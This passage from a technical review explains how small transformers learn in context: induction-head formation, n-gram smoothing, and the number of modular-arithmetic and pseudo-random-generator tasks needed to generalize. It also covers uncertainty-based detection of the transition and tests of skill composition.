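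The second test varied the sequence length, L. The growth of β mainly determines when the induction head forms, so the formation time should scale as L / log L. Going from 512 to 1,024 states should multiply it by about 1.8. Ordinary training is autoregressive, so the loss covers the predictions at every position. Averaging the slope over all context lengths gives 2L / (log L)², and the same doubling should then multiply the time by about 1.6. When Gibson and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the gradient as AdamW does, the L / log L law matched both the reduced model and a two-layer transformer without the first feedforward layer.

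They then restored more of the standard design, including learned vectors for the states, full attention matrices and a feedforward readout. The results depended on the optimizer and on how the network encodes position:

| Position encoding and optimizer | Loss at the end only | Loss at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positional bias, SGD | L / log L, as predicted | Consistent with L / (log L)² |
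| Relative positional bias, AdamW | Still depends on length | Roughly constant |
| Rotary encoding, AdamW | Prediction fails | Prediction fails |

A relative positional bias is a learned number added to the attention score for each distance between positions, which keeps position separate from content. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If longer sequences only make the gradients smaller, this division cancels the effect, which would explain why the formation time is constant. Rotary encoding rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on position, so position and content share the same weights. The theory does not cover how those weights change.

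How β and δ changed also depended on the initial size of the attention weights. With large initial weights, β grew faster but still roughly linearly, and δ gained a quadratic part even when the short-range bias was present. With small initial weights, neither parameter followed a simple law.

These exceptions cover common ways of training transformers, including those in the main experiments. Edelman and colleagues used AdamW, and Gibson and colleagues used both AdamW and rotary encoding in the full transformer with which they studied fixed sets of chains. The theory gives a plausible reason why such networks leave the plateau toward the induction head, but its formula for how long the head takes to form does not apply to them. That time matters when the number of chains is limited, because a memorizing circuit may then form first.

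### Longer histories and interpolation

Edelman and colleagues extended the task to sequences in which the next state depends on the previous two. With S states, there are S² pairs, each with its own distribution over the next state. The best method is to count trigrams, or runs of three states. A transformer with three attention heads in each layer, trained on sequences of 200 states, went through four stages: uniform guessing, unigrams, bigrams and trigrams. Networks with one head per layer did no better than bigram counting.

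D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, built a circuit for such longer histories by hand. The first layer has one copying head for each earlier state that the next state depends on, and a single head in the second layer does the matching. They also showed that the circuit counts exact matches when attention is extremely strong. At moderate strength, some attention also goes to positions that match only partly or not at all, so the output is a mixture of estimates based on histories of different lengths.

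For chains in which only the current state matters, the mixture has two parts, the bigram and unigram estimates. If the first layer copies the previous state exactly, the share of the bigram estimate is

γNᵢ / (γNᵢ + L − 1), with γ = e^β − 1

where Nᵢ is the number of earlier departures from the current state. In the nine-state example, Nᵢ is 3 and L − 1 is 8. If a matching position gets seven times the weight of any other, γ is 6 and the bigram share is 18/26, or about 69%. The prediction is then 0.54 for C, 0.31 for B and 0.15 for A, close to the add-one estimate of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. When the current state has occurred only rarely, the unigram share rises automatically. The formula also connects the two stages of training, since β = 0 gives pure unigram counting and a very large β gives pure bigram counting.

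Statisticians have long used mixtures of this kind, called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, to deal with sparse counts in language models. The classical method uses the same shares for all texts, while the induction head's shares depend on the counts in each sequence. With longer histories, the induction head also uses matches with gaps, such as a position where the older state agrees but the more recent one does not.

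A special token at the start of the sequence allows another kind of smoothing. If the second layer always attends to this token, and the token contributes equally to every state, this adds a constant to each count. In the example, a start token with three times the weight of one exact match, and no weight on any other position, gives exactly the add-one estimate.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether transformers learn these solutions in training, using sequences over five states in which the next state depends on the previous two. There are 25 such pairs, so a sequence of 64 states contains only about 2.5 examples of what follows each pair on average, which makes plain counting unreliable. When the next-state distributions for different pairs were unrelated, trained transformers came close to the ideal predictor both with and without a start token. Transformers without the token spread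 their attention over partial matches, while those with it attended to exact matches and to the token itself.

In another version of the task, pairs that ended in the same state had similar distributions, so partial matches were informative. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers did as well as fully trained transformers, including a standard one with feedforward layers, and all of them beat methods that add a fixed constant to the counts. The trained networks gave more weight to a match on the most recent state than on the older one, which fits how the sequences were made. D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove that these weights are optimal, and the best settings remain an open problem for both versions of the task.

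## How many modular arithmetic tasks a model needs to solve new ones (2024)

Edelman and colleagues gave their networks an endless supply of Markov chains. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, chose a family of only 841 tasks, which allowed them to train on a known share of the family and test on the rest. Each task is a function of two numbers,

z = ax + by mod 29

where "mod 29" means keeping the remainder after division by 29. All the numbers run from 0 to 28, so there are 29² = 841 coefficient pairs (a, b), and each pair defines one task. The design extends earlier experiments on grokking, in which a network trained on a single modular function suddenly starts to get held-out inputs right, long after it has fitted its training data.

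A sequence contains up to 32 examples of one function, written x₁, y₁, z₁, x₂, y₂, z₂, …, with one token for each number. The coefficient pair never appears, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The training loss includes only the predictions of z, because x and y are random.

The functions have no noise, so two examples usually determine the task. Suppose the input (2, 1) gives 11 and the input (1, 4) gives 23. Then 2a + b = 11 and a + 4b = 23. The only solution is a = 3 and b = 5. For the input (10, 20), the answer is 30 + 100 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 14. Two examples fail to determine the task only if one input is a multiple of the other, which happens less than 4% of the time with random inputs.

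A memorizing predictor can identify the task slightly sooner by ruling out the stored pairs that contradict the examples. One example rules out all but about one in 29 of the wrong pairs, which leaves about one wrong pair with 32 stored tasks and about nine with 256. A second example then removes nearly all of those nine. Memorizing therefore has an advantage only in the first few answers, and that advantage shrinks as the number of stored tasks grows.

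The stored coefficient pairs don't help on an unseen task, because two different pairs give the same answer on exactly 29 of the 841 possible inputs, which is no better than guessing (one in 29). Unlike a linear function or Markov chain, an unseen modular task therefore can't be approximated by a similar training task, so high accuracy on unseen tasks is good evidence of a general strategy even when M is large.

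### Two splits and four phases

He and colleagues divided the coefficient pairs into seen and unseen tasks, and the 841 possible inputs (x, y) into seen and unseen inputs. An unseen input contains no new numbers, so (7, 12) may be missing from the training data while 7 and 12 both appear in other pairs.

The two splits give four sets of sequences. The network trains on seen tasks with seen inputs, and the other three sets serve as tests. He and colleagues counted a set as solved if accuracy on the last answer in the sequence was above 75%. They then varied the task count and the share of inputs used in training, and found four phases:

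| Phase | Seen tasks, unseen inputs | Unseen tasks, seen inputs | Unseen tasks, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes tasks and inputs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Generalizes only within seen tasks | Solves | Fails | Fails |
| Solves unseen tasks, but only on seen inputs | Solves | Solves | Fails |
| Solves unseen tasks on any input | Solves | Solves | Solves |

A model that generalizes only within seen tasks has learned modular arithmetic, since it can apply a stored coefficient pair to numbers it never saw together. But it cannot work out a coefficient pair that it has not stored.

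### Six layers and 256 tasks

The main model had six layers, vectors of 512 numbers and about 19 million weights. He and colleagues trained it for 200,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. Training on more of the inputs helped it solve seen tasks on unseen inputs, as in the original grokking experiments. Its ability to solve unseen tasks depended mostly on M.

The six-layer model solved unseen tasks when it was trained on at least 256 tasks, about 30% of the family. As its accuracy on unseen tasks rose, its accuracy on the training tasks fell. Models trained on more tasks needed fewer examples in the context to answer correctly.

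With M = 256 training tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks rose during training and then declined, a transient generalization like the one Singh and colleagues had described. With M = 512, the model could still solve unseen tasks at the end of training. In the view of He and colleagues, memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and at 256 tasks the memorizing circuits are suppressed for a while but eventually dominate.

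The evidence for this competition is the loss on unseen tasks at the end of training, measured after each further example in the context. With few training tasks, the loss rose as the context grew, because the model kept treating the sequence as one of its stored tasks. With many training tasks, the loss fell steadily. With an intermediate number, it rose after the first example and fell later. Crossing out the stored pairs that don't fit the examples may explain why the first example is the harmful one. After one example from an unseen task, several of 256 stored pairs still fit, and a model that predicts from them will usually be wrong. After two or three examples, hardly any stored pair fits.

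He and colleagues attribute the change of strategy to limited capacity, arguing that a model with too many tasks to store has to find the coefficients from the context. But storage space alone can't be the limit. A coefficient pair takes about 10 bits, so 256 of them take about 2,500 bits. Even complete tables of answers for 256 tasks would take only about a million bits, far less than 19 million weights can hold. And if memorizing circuits do eventually prevail at 256 tasks, the network evidently has room for them. The limit seems more likely to be how easily gradient descent can build and maintain a circuit that distinguishes hundreds of tasks, especially under weight decay.

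### Shallower networks and larger primes

Networks with four and two layers also needed many training tasks before they could solve unseen ones, but they did worse on both seen and unseen tasks. At M = 256, the four-layer model ended training with a mixture of the two strategies. Its loss on unseen tasks jumped after one example, then dropped markedly with more examples. He and colleagues first say that the shallower models show no transience, but their additional training curves show that it can occur with four layers. The transience disappeared when they added tasks or training inputs.

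A model needed at least two layers to solve unseen tasks, and at M = 256 the two-layer model still failed on them. With more training tasks it learned to solve unseen ones, but its training accuracy fell drastically. At M = 512, the jump in loss after one example was absent at all three depths.

Raventós and colleagues found the opposite effect of depth in linear regression, where extra layers raised the number of tasks that their smaller model needed. The two results are compatible if depth helps with both memorizing tasks and carrying out the general method. A deeper network can memorize more tasks, which raises the threshold, but a network that is too shallow can't carry out the general method well, however many tasks it trains on. The two- and four-layer models do use different methods for unseen tasks.

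According to He and colleagues, the two-layer model also goes directly from memorizing to solving unseen tasks, skipping the phase of generalizing only within seen tasks. They attribute this to the model's low capacity. But they also write that the four phases hold at other depths, so the skipped phase may be very small rather than absent.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, also found that performance depended sharply on depth in a related problem. Their sequences follow the rule xₜ₊₁ = (axₜ + c) mod m, a simple way for computers to generate random-looking numbers. When m was the same in every sequence, a transformer with one layer and one attention head could predict sequences with unseen values of a and c. When m was also unseen, the transformer needed at least three layers. Tao and colleagues note that such jumps are hard to interpret,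 because a shallow network may be unable to represent the solution or gradient descent may fail to find it.

He and colleagues replaced 29 with larger primes to see how the threshold depends on the size of the family. There are 1,369 coefficient pairs with 37 and 2,209 with 47. The six-layer model needed more training tasks as the prime grew, but three primes are too few to tell whether the threshold is a fixed share of the family. They also lowered the learning rate for the two larger primes, so the prime was not the only difference between the runs.

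### Rectangles and shared inputs

The number 256 also depends on how He and colleagues chose the tasks and filled the batches. They picked coefficient pairs in groups of four rather than independently. Each group contained all four combinations of two values of a and two values of b, which form the corners of a rectangle in the table of all pairs, so a training set of 256 tasks has 64 rectangles. They reasoned that a model would learn a new pair more easily if it had already learned one of the two coefficients from another task.

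Every batch contained all the training tasks in equal numbers, and all the tasks shared the same inputs in the same order. With 256 tasks and 1,024 sequences, a batch consists of four lists of inputs, each answered under all 256 tasks. Here is one rectangle applied to the two inputs from the earlier example:

| Task (a, b) | Answer to (2, 1) | Answer to (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 11 | 23 |
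| (3, 6) | 12 | 27 |
| (4, 5) | 13 | 24 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 28 |

The rows differ only in their coefficients, so any difference between the answers must come from the coefficients. Changing b from 5 to 6 adds 1 to the answer for (2, 1) and 4 to the answer for (1, 4), whatever a is. The fourth row is also the sum of the second and third rows minus the first. Rectangles therefore fill the training set with tasks that are related in very simple ways.

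When He and colleagues sampled the batches independently, the models did not train. Without the special choice of tasks and batches, the loss typically stopped at about 3.0. Guessing uniformly among 29 numbers gives a loss of log 29 ≈ 3.37, so the models had learned very little. A model would also have a loss of about 3.0 if it solved 11% of the tasks perfectly and guessed on the rest. This fits He and colleagues' explanation that training tends to settle on solutions that handle only a handful of tasks.

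A successful run shows the same tendency at its start. A four-layer model trained on 256 tasks improved on six of them almost immediately, while the others stayed unsolved for some time. It eventually learned more of the tasks, but with the help of the special batches.

Two properties of independent sampling probably make it harder to get past this stage. First, tasks get unequal shares of each batch. An average batch of 1,024 random draws misses about five tasks out of 256, or about 69 out of 512. Tasks that the model already solves may then gain a further advantage by chance. Second, each task comes with different inputs, so the model can't compare the tasks' answers to the same question. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the same input at different positions in different sequences confuses the model.

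The arithmetic makes this noise more damaging. If all 841 coefficient pairs are equally likely, one example gives no information about a query's answer unless the query is a multiple of that example's input. Most of the benefit comes only when the model combines examples, so the useful part of the gradient is small early in training, and random variation between batches can easily hide it. The parities on which Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers failed posed a similar problem, because a partial solution gave no benefit.

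He and colleagues don't separate the effects of equal shares and shared inputs, so their results don't show which matters more. The rectangles seem less essential. The researchers also mapped the phases for randomly chosen coefficient pairs, keeping the batch design but using a lower learning rate than in the main experiment and taking the best of two runs instead of three.

### What the threshold of 256 measures

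Training on 256 tasks is not enough in itself, because with independent batches the same network can fail to learn even those tasks. Adding more tasks would not obviously help, since the model then struggles to learn any sizable set of tasks. The threshold applies to models that have overcome this difficulty.

The number of tasks needed also depends on when the model is tested. The phase diagram for the six-layer model uses early stopping, which means it shows each network at a favourable point in training rather than at the end. With 60% of the inputs used for training, the model trained on 256 tasks had lost its ability to solve unseen tasks by the end. For that share of inputs, a diagram based on the final networks would put the threshold between 256 and 512 tasks.

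He and colleagues set weight decay to 2.0, well above a common AdamW default of 0.01. They chose this value after trying four settings between 0.5 and 5.0 on the two-layer model, and used it for the deeper models too. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the threshold in linear regression, so a model trained with an ordinary setting might well need more modular tasks.

Goddard and colleagues found that the number of training tasks a model needs also depends on how widely the tasks are spread. They trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 linear functions. The functions' weight vectors came from a cap on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the cap ranged from a small patch to the whole sphere. With few tasks, the models failed on new tasks even from inside the cap. With more tasks, they handled new tasks inside the cap, but they handled tasks from the rest of the sphere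 only if the cap was also large.

This measure of spread has no direct equivalent in modular arithmetic, where a small change in a coefficient pair changes the answer to nearly every input. The rectangles show that the choice of tasks can also matter because of how the tasks relate to each other.

The later experiments on random-looking numbers suggest that modular rules don't always need special batches. Tao and colleagues sampled their parameters uniformly and started each sequence from a random number. Their models generalized well to an unseen m once the number of distinct m values in training reached about a quarter of the test m, or 512 values for m = 2,048. Unlike the linear functions, these sequences contain patterns that are easy to learn first. Some sequences repeat within the context, so the model can predict them by copying, which it learned to do early in training. It solved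 sequences with longer periods later, at about the same time as it began to handle an unseen m. Models trained only on long-period sequences still generalized, so the copying stage is not essential. When m is a power of two, the last binary digits of the numbers also repeat at short intervals, so the model can predict part of each number even in long-period sequences.

### A replication with uncertainty estimates

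In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) repeated the experiment with the six-layer network, keeping the rectangles and the shared inputs. They used 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 training tasks, between 30% and 80% of the inputs, and four random seeds for each combination.

The models solved unseen tasks on seen inputs when trained on 256 or 512 tasks, whatever share of the inputs they trained on. They solved unseen tasks on unseen inputs only at the highest task counts, and success also depended on the share of inputs. Whether a model can infer a new coefficient pair therefore depends largely on the number of training tasks, but the model also needs to train on enough input pairs to learn arithmetic that works on the ones left out.

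The replication used a weight decay of 1 for ordinary training, half the original value, and the threshold for seen inputs stayed at 256 tasks. It could not have detected a small shift in that threshold, because Qchohi and Rossi tested nothing between 128 and 256 tasks. It also doesn't test whether the ability at 256 tasks persists with longer training, because those runs took 100,000 steps, half as many as in the original experiment. The runs with 512 tasks took 200,000 steps.

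Qchohi and Rossi wanted to know whether the transition could be detected without checking the model's answers. Their method treats the trained weights as uncertain. Instead of one network, it considers many slightly different networks that are all plausible given the training data, and asks whether they agree. They used two ways of generating these networks:

- IVON, a training method that learns an average and a spread for every weight.
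- A last-layer Laplace approximation, which trains one network in the usual way and then estimates how much its final layer could vary.

Disagreement between the sampled networks is called epistemic uncertainty. For an input sequence x and S sampled sets of weights θ₁ to θ_S, it is

EU(x) = H[(1/S) Σₛ p(z | x, θₛ)] − (1/S) Σₛ H[p(z | x, θₛ)]

where H is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and log 29 when it is spread evenly over all 29. The first term is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The second, called aleatoric uncertainty, is the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two networks are each certain of a different answer, the first term is log 2 and the second is zero, so the epistemic uncertainty is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If both spread their probability evenly over all the answers, the two terms are equal and the epistemic uncertainty is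 zero.

Epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total uncertainty when there were few training tasks. It fell sharply at 256 and 512 tasks under both methods, closely matching the rise in accuracy on unseen tasks. On the hardest test, which combined unseen tasks with unseen inputs, IVON reached competitive accuracy only when training used the largest shares of the inputs, while the networks behind the Laplace estimates succeeded under more conditions.

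The fall in epistemic uncertainty is a useful signal because it can be computed without the correct answers. But it measures only how much the networks agree, and they can all give the same wrong answer or all guess evenly among the possible answers, so a low value alone doesn't show success. Low values coincided with high accuracy in these experiments, but Qchohi and Rossi needed the correct answers to establish that.

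The aleatoric part is even harder to interpret, because it normally represents noise in the data that no model could remove, and modular functions have no noise. It still stayed high at 256 and 512 tasks, so it must come from individual networks spreading their probability over several answers when the context already determines the right one.

Qchohi and Rossi also tested models trained on 256 tasks and 80% of the inputs, giving them between 1 and 32 examples in the context. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose steadily, but epistemic uncertainty rose at first and then fell sharply. This pattern makes sense if the sampled networks all start with vague predictions, favour different coefficient pairs after a few examples, and agree once further examples rule out the wrong ones. When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the answers in the context with random numbers, accuracy declined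 smoothly and both kinds of uncertainty grew.

### The peak before the transition

During training, epistemic uncertainty peaked before test accuracy passed the threshold for success. Qchohi and Rossi offer an explanation based on a much simpler model, Bayesian linear regression with more training examples than weights. In this model, the errors on training data and new data eventually shrink at the same exponential rate. The combination of weights that is slowest to learn, which is the one the training inputs carry the least information about, sets this rate.

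The error on new data is larger by a constant factor, 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ = d/n. This factor is 4 when λ is 0.25 and 100 when λ is 0.81. Because it starts from a higher level and falls at the same rate, the error on new data takes longer to reach any given value. The delay is approximately

Δt ≈ log[1/(1 − √λ)] / [(n/σ²)(1 − √λ)² + 1/τ²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise that the model assumes and τ² is the variance of its prior over the weights. The delay grows quickly as λ approaches 1.

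Qchohi and Rossi get an uncertainty peak by calling a prediction correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε, then computing the uncertainty about whether a sampled set of weights will predict correctly. That uncertainty is greatest when the chance of success is one half, at an excess loss of about 1.10ε. The peak comes before accuracy reaches 95%, which requires the excess loss to fall to ε/8. The gap between the training and test peaks follows the same formula as the gap between the training and test accuracies.

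The linear model matches the transformers only loosely. The quantity that peaks in the linear model depends on the correct answer, unlike the measure that Qchohi and Rossi applied to the transformers. In the cases they work out, the linear model's more usual epistemic uncertainty doesn't peak but rises or falls steadily, depending on whether the initial spread of the weights is smaller or larger than the final one. The linear model also has only one task, so it may explain a delay in generalization but not a threshold at 256 tasks.

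## How models combine arithmetic skills to solve unseen tasks (2024–2025)

He and colleagues also studied a two-layer and a four-layer model, both trained on 512 of the 841 tasks, and inferred two methods the models use to solve unseen tasks.

Both methods rely on the functions being linear. Multiplying an input by a number multiplies its answer by the same number, and adding two inputs adds their answers, all mod 29. For example, the unseen coefficient pair (6, 6) gives the function z = 6x + 6y mod 29, and the context contains two examples of it, (1, 2) → 18 and (3, 1) → 24.

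Ratio matching uses a single example whose input is a multiple of the query. The query (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), whose output is 18, so the answer is 2 × 18 = 36, which is 7 mod 29. The method is named after the ratio y/x, which is the same for all multiples of an input (x, y). Dividing y by x mod 29 means finding the number that gives y when multiplied by x. The ratio of (3, 1) is 10, because 3 × 10 = 30, which is 1 mod 29.

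The query (4, 3) has a ratio of 8, while the examples have ratios of 2 and 10, so ratio matching gives no answer. Modular regression can still solve it by combining the examples. Since (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), the answer is 18 + 24 = 42, which leaves 13. In general, modular regression finds multipliers cᵢ such that

(x, y) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) mod 29, and predicts z = Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ mod 29

Ratio matching is the special case with only one nonzero multiplier.

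Modular regression can answer far more queries than ratio matching. Every input except (0, 0) has 28 nonzero multiples, counting itself. Ten examples therefore let ratio matching answer at most 10 × 28 + 1 = 281 of the 841 inputs, where the added 1 is for (0, 0), whose answer is always 0. Even with the 31 random examples available at the end of a full sequence, ratio matching would cover only about 65% of queries, below the 75% threshold for success. Modular regression can answer all 841 from two examples, as long as neither input is a multiple of the other.

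### Answers on all 841 inputs

He et al. gave each model some examples of the (6, 6) task and then tested it on every possible input. After one example, both models were right only on multiples of that example. This fits ratio matching but is weak evidence for it, because no method could determine the other answers from one example.

The results after about ten examples are more informative, because ten examples almost always determine the whole function. At that point, the four-layer model was nearly perfect, but the two-layer model still relied largely on ratio matching and struggled to combine examples.

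He and colleagues also put wrong answers into the context. One wrong answer made no difference to the four-layer model in long sequences, and the model still performed well when about 40% of the answers were wrong. The two-layer model did much worse. The two methods would predict this difference. Among 31 random examples, only about one on average is a multiple of the query, so a single wrong answer can leave ratio matching without a usable example. Modular regression can use many different pairs of examples. With 40% of the answers wrong, 36% of the pairs are still entirely correct and give the same prediction, while the predictions from the other pairs scatter. The four-layer model is probably combining many examples, and He and colleagues suggest that it takes a weighted average.

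None of these tests can distinguish modular regression from a method that first works out a and b. In the example, solving for the coefficients gives a = b = 6, and applying them to (4, 3) gives 13 again. The two methods always agree when the examples are correct. The LessWrong post *paper club he et al on modular arithmetic part i* favours the view that the general circuits combine rules of thumb that improve with more examples, rather than inferring a and b directly. The post describes this view as partly reading between the lines.

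### Discrete logarithms and circles

He and colleagues looked at the models' internal vectors to find out how the models multiply and divide. Their plots label each number by its discrete logarithm, which is how many times 1 must be multiplied by 27, taking remainders mod 29, to reach that number. The sequence begins 1, 27, 4, 21, 16, so 27 has logarithm 1 and 4 has logarithm 2. It passes through all 28 nonzero numbers before it returns to 1.

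Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, keeping the remainder after division by 28. For example, 3 and 5 have logarithms 19 and 22, which add up to 41 and leave 13, the logarithm of 15. If a network arranges the numbers around a circle in this order, multiplication and division become rotations. Inputs with the same ratio also have the same difference between their logarithms:

| Input (x, y) | log x | log y | log y − log x, mod 28 | Ratio y/x |
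|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| (2, 4) | 15 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 19 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 19 | 17 | 8 |

He and colleagues break the two methods down into three skills: encoding numbers in a form that suits modular operations, multiplication, and addition. Ratio matching needs the first two, and modular regression needs all three.

The evidence for the encoding comes from a first-layer attention head in the two-layer model. This head attends only to the current token and the two before it. He et al. ran the model on all 841 inputs and applied principal component analysis to the head's outputs at x and y, to find the directions in which they varied most. The outputs formed small circles arranged around a large one when plotted along the top two directions, a pattern the paper calls a "circle-of-circles". The value of x determined the position on the large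 circle, and zero, which has no logarithm, lay at the centre. The same pattern appeared for other tasks and at other positions in the sequence.

A second-layer head, which also attends to earlier examples, produced similar circles that changed with the task and the position, so it seems to carry information about the task from the context. The four-layer model had a head like the first one, except that its circle wound around twice.

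In models trained on fewer tasks, which could not solve unseen ones, the attention patterns became patchy and the circles lost their shape. The circles therefore occur alongside the general strategy, but this comparison doesn't show that the models need them. They are also only part of what the heads compute, since the two main directions account for about 40% of the variation in the first head's output and about 20% in the second's.

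### Good evidence for division, less for addition

For multiplication, He and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a layer's output vectors for different inputs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Inputs with the same ratio y/x had similar vectors in the third layer of the four-layer model and the first layer of the two-layer model. The ratio never appears in the training sequences, so the models must have computed it. Units in the feedforward layers also responded to x and y in highly regular patterns, and He and colleagues conclude that these layers carry out division.

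The four-layer model's method changed as it saw more examples. After two examples, its last-layer vectors were the same for nearly all queries, except those whose ratio matched that of an example. The model was therefore still matching ratios, although two examples are normally enough for modular regression. With more examples, queries with the same answer had similar vectors. The two-layer model showed signs only of ratio matching at every stage.

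He et al. treat the later pattern as a signature of modular regression, but any model that answers correctly should show it, because the last layer's output directly determines the prediction. In the feedforward layers, they found no clear sign of the addition circuits that earlier work had found in networks trained on modular addition. The best evidence that the four-layer model adds examples together is still its behaviour, since it correctly answers queries that aren't multiples of any example.

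He et al. attribute the two-layer model's weakness at addition to limited capacity. Its first layer computes ratios and its second matches them, so a more specific reason may be that no layer remains to combine the results.

Changing the answers in the context is a causal test of how the models use their examples. The evidence about the internal components is correlational, because He and colleagues did not remove or replace the heads that show circular patterns to see whether the predictions changed.

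### Interventions on models that predict random-looking numbers

Tao and colleagues ran such tests on their models of the rule xₜ₊₁ = (axₜ + c) mod m. When m is a power of two, the last binary digits repeat at short intervals, so it is useful to copy them from earlier numbers. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence starting at 0 continues 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8. Numbers four steps apart, such as 0, 4 and 8, have the same last two binary digits, and numbers eight steps apart have the same last three. In general, a model can copy the last k digits from 2ᵏ steps back.

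The accuracy of a one-layer model trained with m fixed at 2,048 jumped each time the context reached another power of two, and its attention was strongest at the largest power of two that fitted into the context. When Tao and colleagues blocked all attention except this strongest link, the model could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones, so predicting the high digits depends on the weaker links.

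If m is unseen, the model first has to infer it. One head in the first layer attended to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of m. Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output on a sequence with m = 2,048 with its output from a sequence with m = 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads never had this effect.

Other first-layer heads grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by small numbers such as 3, 4 or 14. For m = 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², overwriting the head for 14 with a constant destroyed the model's ability to predict the part of the number that depends on 7. Accuracy on the parts that depend on 2 and 3 fell less and stayed above chance. These results show that individual heads contribute specific parts of the computation, but Tao and colleagues could not fully explain how the model computes the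 higher digits when m is unseen.

### How many generators a model needs

Each choice of a, c and m is a separate task. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy on an unseen m depended mainly on how many different values of m were in training, and only slightly on how many values of a and c were. This makes sense because m determines the pattern of repeating digits, whatever a and c are.

With m fixed, training on a tiny share of the task family can be enough for a model to generalize. At m = 2³², there are 2⁶¹ pairs (a, c) that make the sequence run through all possible numbers before it repeats. Tao and colleagues trained on 2²⁰ of them, about one in two trillion, whereas He and colleagues' models needed about 30% of their much smaller task family. Training at m = 2³² was unreliable, however, and only one of five models reached and kept 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

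Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to permuted generators, which scramble each number by shifting and rotating its binary digits and output only part of it. The default generator in the NumPy software library is one of these. For modulus m = 2¹⁶, a four-layer model learned to predict sequences from unseen pairs (a, c) with near-perfect accuracy after 128 numbers.

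| Setting | Training tasks | Result on unseen parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generator, m fixed at 2³² | 1,024 values of a × 1,024 of c | One model in five reached and kept 100% |
| Simple generator, unseen m up to 2¹⁶ | 32,768 values of m × 128 of a × 1 of c | 60% accuracy, after a context that grows roughly as m^0.24 to m^0.33 |
| Permuted generator, m fixed at 2¹⁶ | 512 values of a × 1,024 of c | Low loss, with little gain from more pairs |

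For the permuted generator, Tao and Barkeshli varied the number of pairs from about 65,000 to 4.2 million, out of more than 500 million possible. With more pairs, training accuracy at the 64th position fell and test accuracy at the 128th rose. They interpret this as a shift from memorizing to more general strategies. But each pair contributed only one sequence and every run had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each sequence about 390 times with the fewest pairs and about 6 times with the most. It may therefore have been memorizing individual sequences rather than tasks.

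Training on more pairs was not enough for larger generators. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch on 4.2 million pairs was still at 4% accuracy at the 640th position after 75,000 steps. When Tao and Barkeshli started from a model trained at m = 2¹⁸ and mixed in a few sequences from the smaller generator, accuracy reached 97%. This result, like He and colleagues' need for special batches, suggests that a general strategy can exist and still be very hard to find through training.

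### What "skill composition" means

He et al. describe their result as skill composition. Some composition is almost guaranteed, because computing ax + by takes both multiplication and addition. They also make the stronger claim that the model first learns to solve the training tasks and then combines the solved tasks into a general solution. A few tasks did become easy before the rest, but they did not test whether the general circuit reuses anything from those tasks.

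In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) ran a stricter test. Their two-layer transformer learned sums mod 59 in which either number could be replaced by a variable, as in "b = 17, b + 19 = ?". They held out about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept some variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. The model reached 99.4% accuracy on the missing number pairs and 99.6% on the new variable positions.

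Exoo and colleagues then isolated the part of the network that adds. They passed two numbers directly through the second attention layer's value and output weights, the feedforward layer and the final readout, bypassing the attention scores. This part alone added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The input to the feedforward layer was also nearly the same whether the sum contained numbers or variables. The model learned to add numbers in about the first 5,000 training steps, and only then learned to fetch the values of variables and feed them into the same adding circuit. This is composition in the stronger sense, because the model reuses a component that works on its own for a second kind of problem. The training data did include sums with variables, so the model had been trained on this combination, though not on the held-out cases.

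Models can also reach high accuracy on unseen tasks with little composition of skills. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on finite groups, which are sets of elements with a multiplication table that follows certain rules. Each sequence listed up to 200 products, using letters for the elements and reassigning them at random for every sequence. Training used only 11 groups, yet the model was almost perfect on unseen groups with eight elements. The number of training tasks was effectively larger than 11, however, because each new assignment of letters gave the model a different table to work out.

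Todd and colleagues built test sequences that only particular methods could solve. With 50 products in the context, the model scored 97% to 100% when it could copy an answer, use the rule that xy often equals yx, recognize an identity element or eliminate impossible answers. It scored only 60% when it had to chain products, for example by using gf = y, xg = d and df = z to conclude that xy = z. Of these methods, chaining is the most similar to combining examples in modular regression, so this model generalized mostly by other methods.

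To test which attention heads cause the copying, the researchers took each head's output from a sequence with a copyable answer and inserted it into a sequence without one. A single head in the third layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. In groups where the order of multiplication matters, the same head also copied the answer for yx to xy, even when this was wrong.

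Language models are trained on far more varied tasks, but they do not reliably compose skills from examples either. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested open-source models with examples of simple tasks and of a task that combined them. The models typically had trouble identifying the combination and selecting the right skills from the examples.

### Curricula for a double exponential

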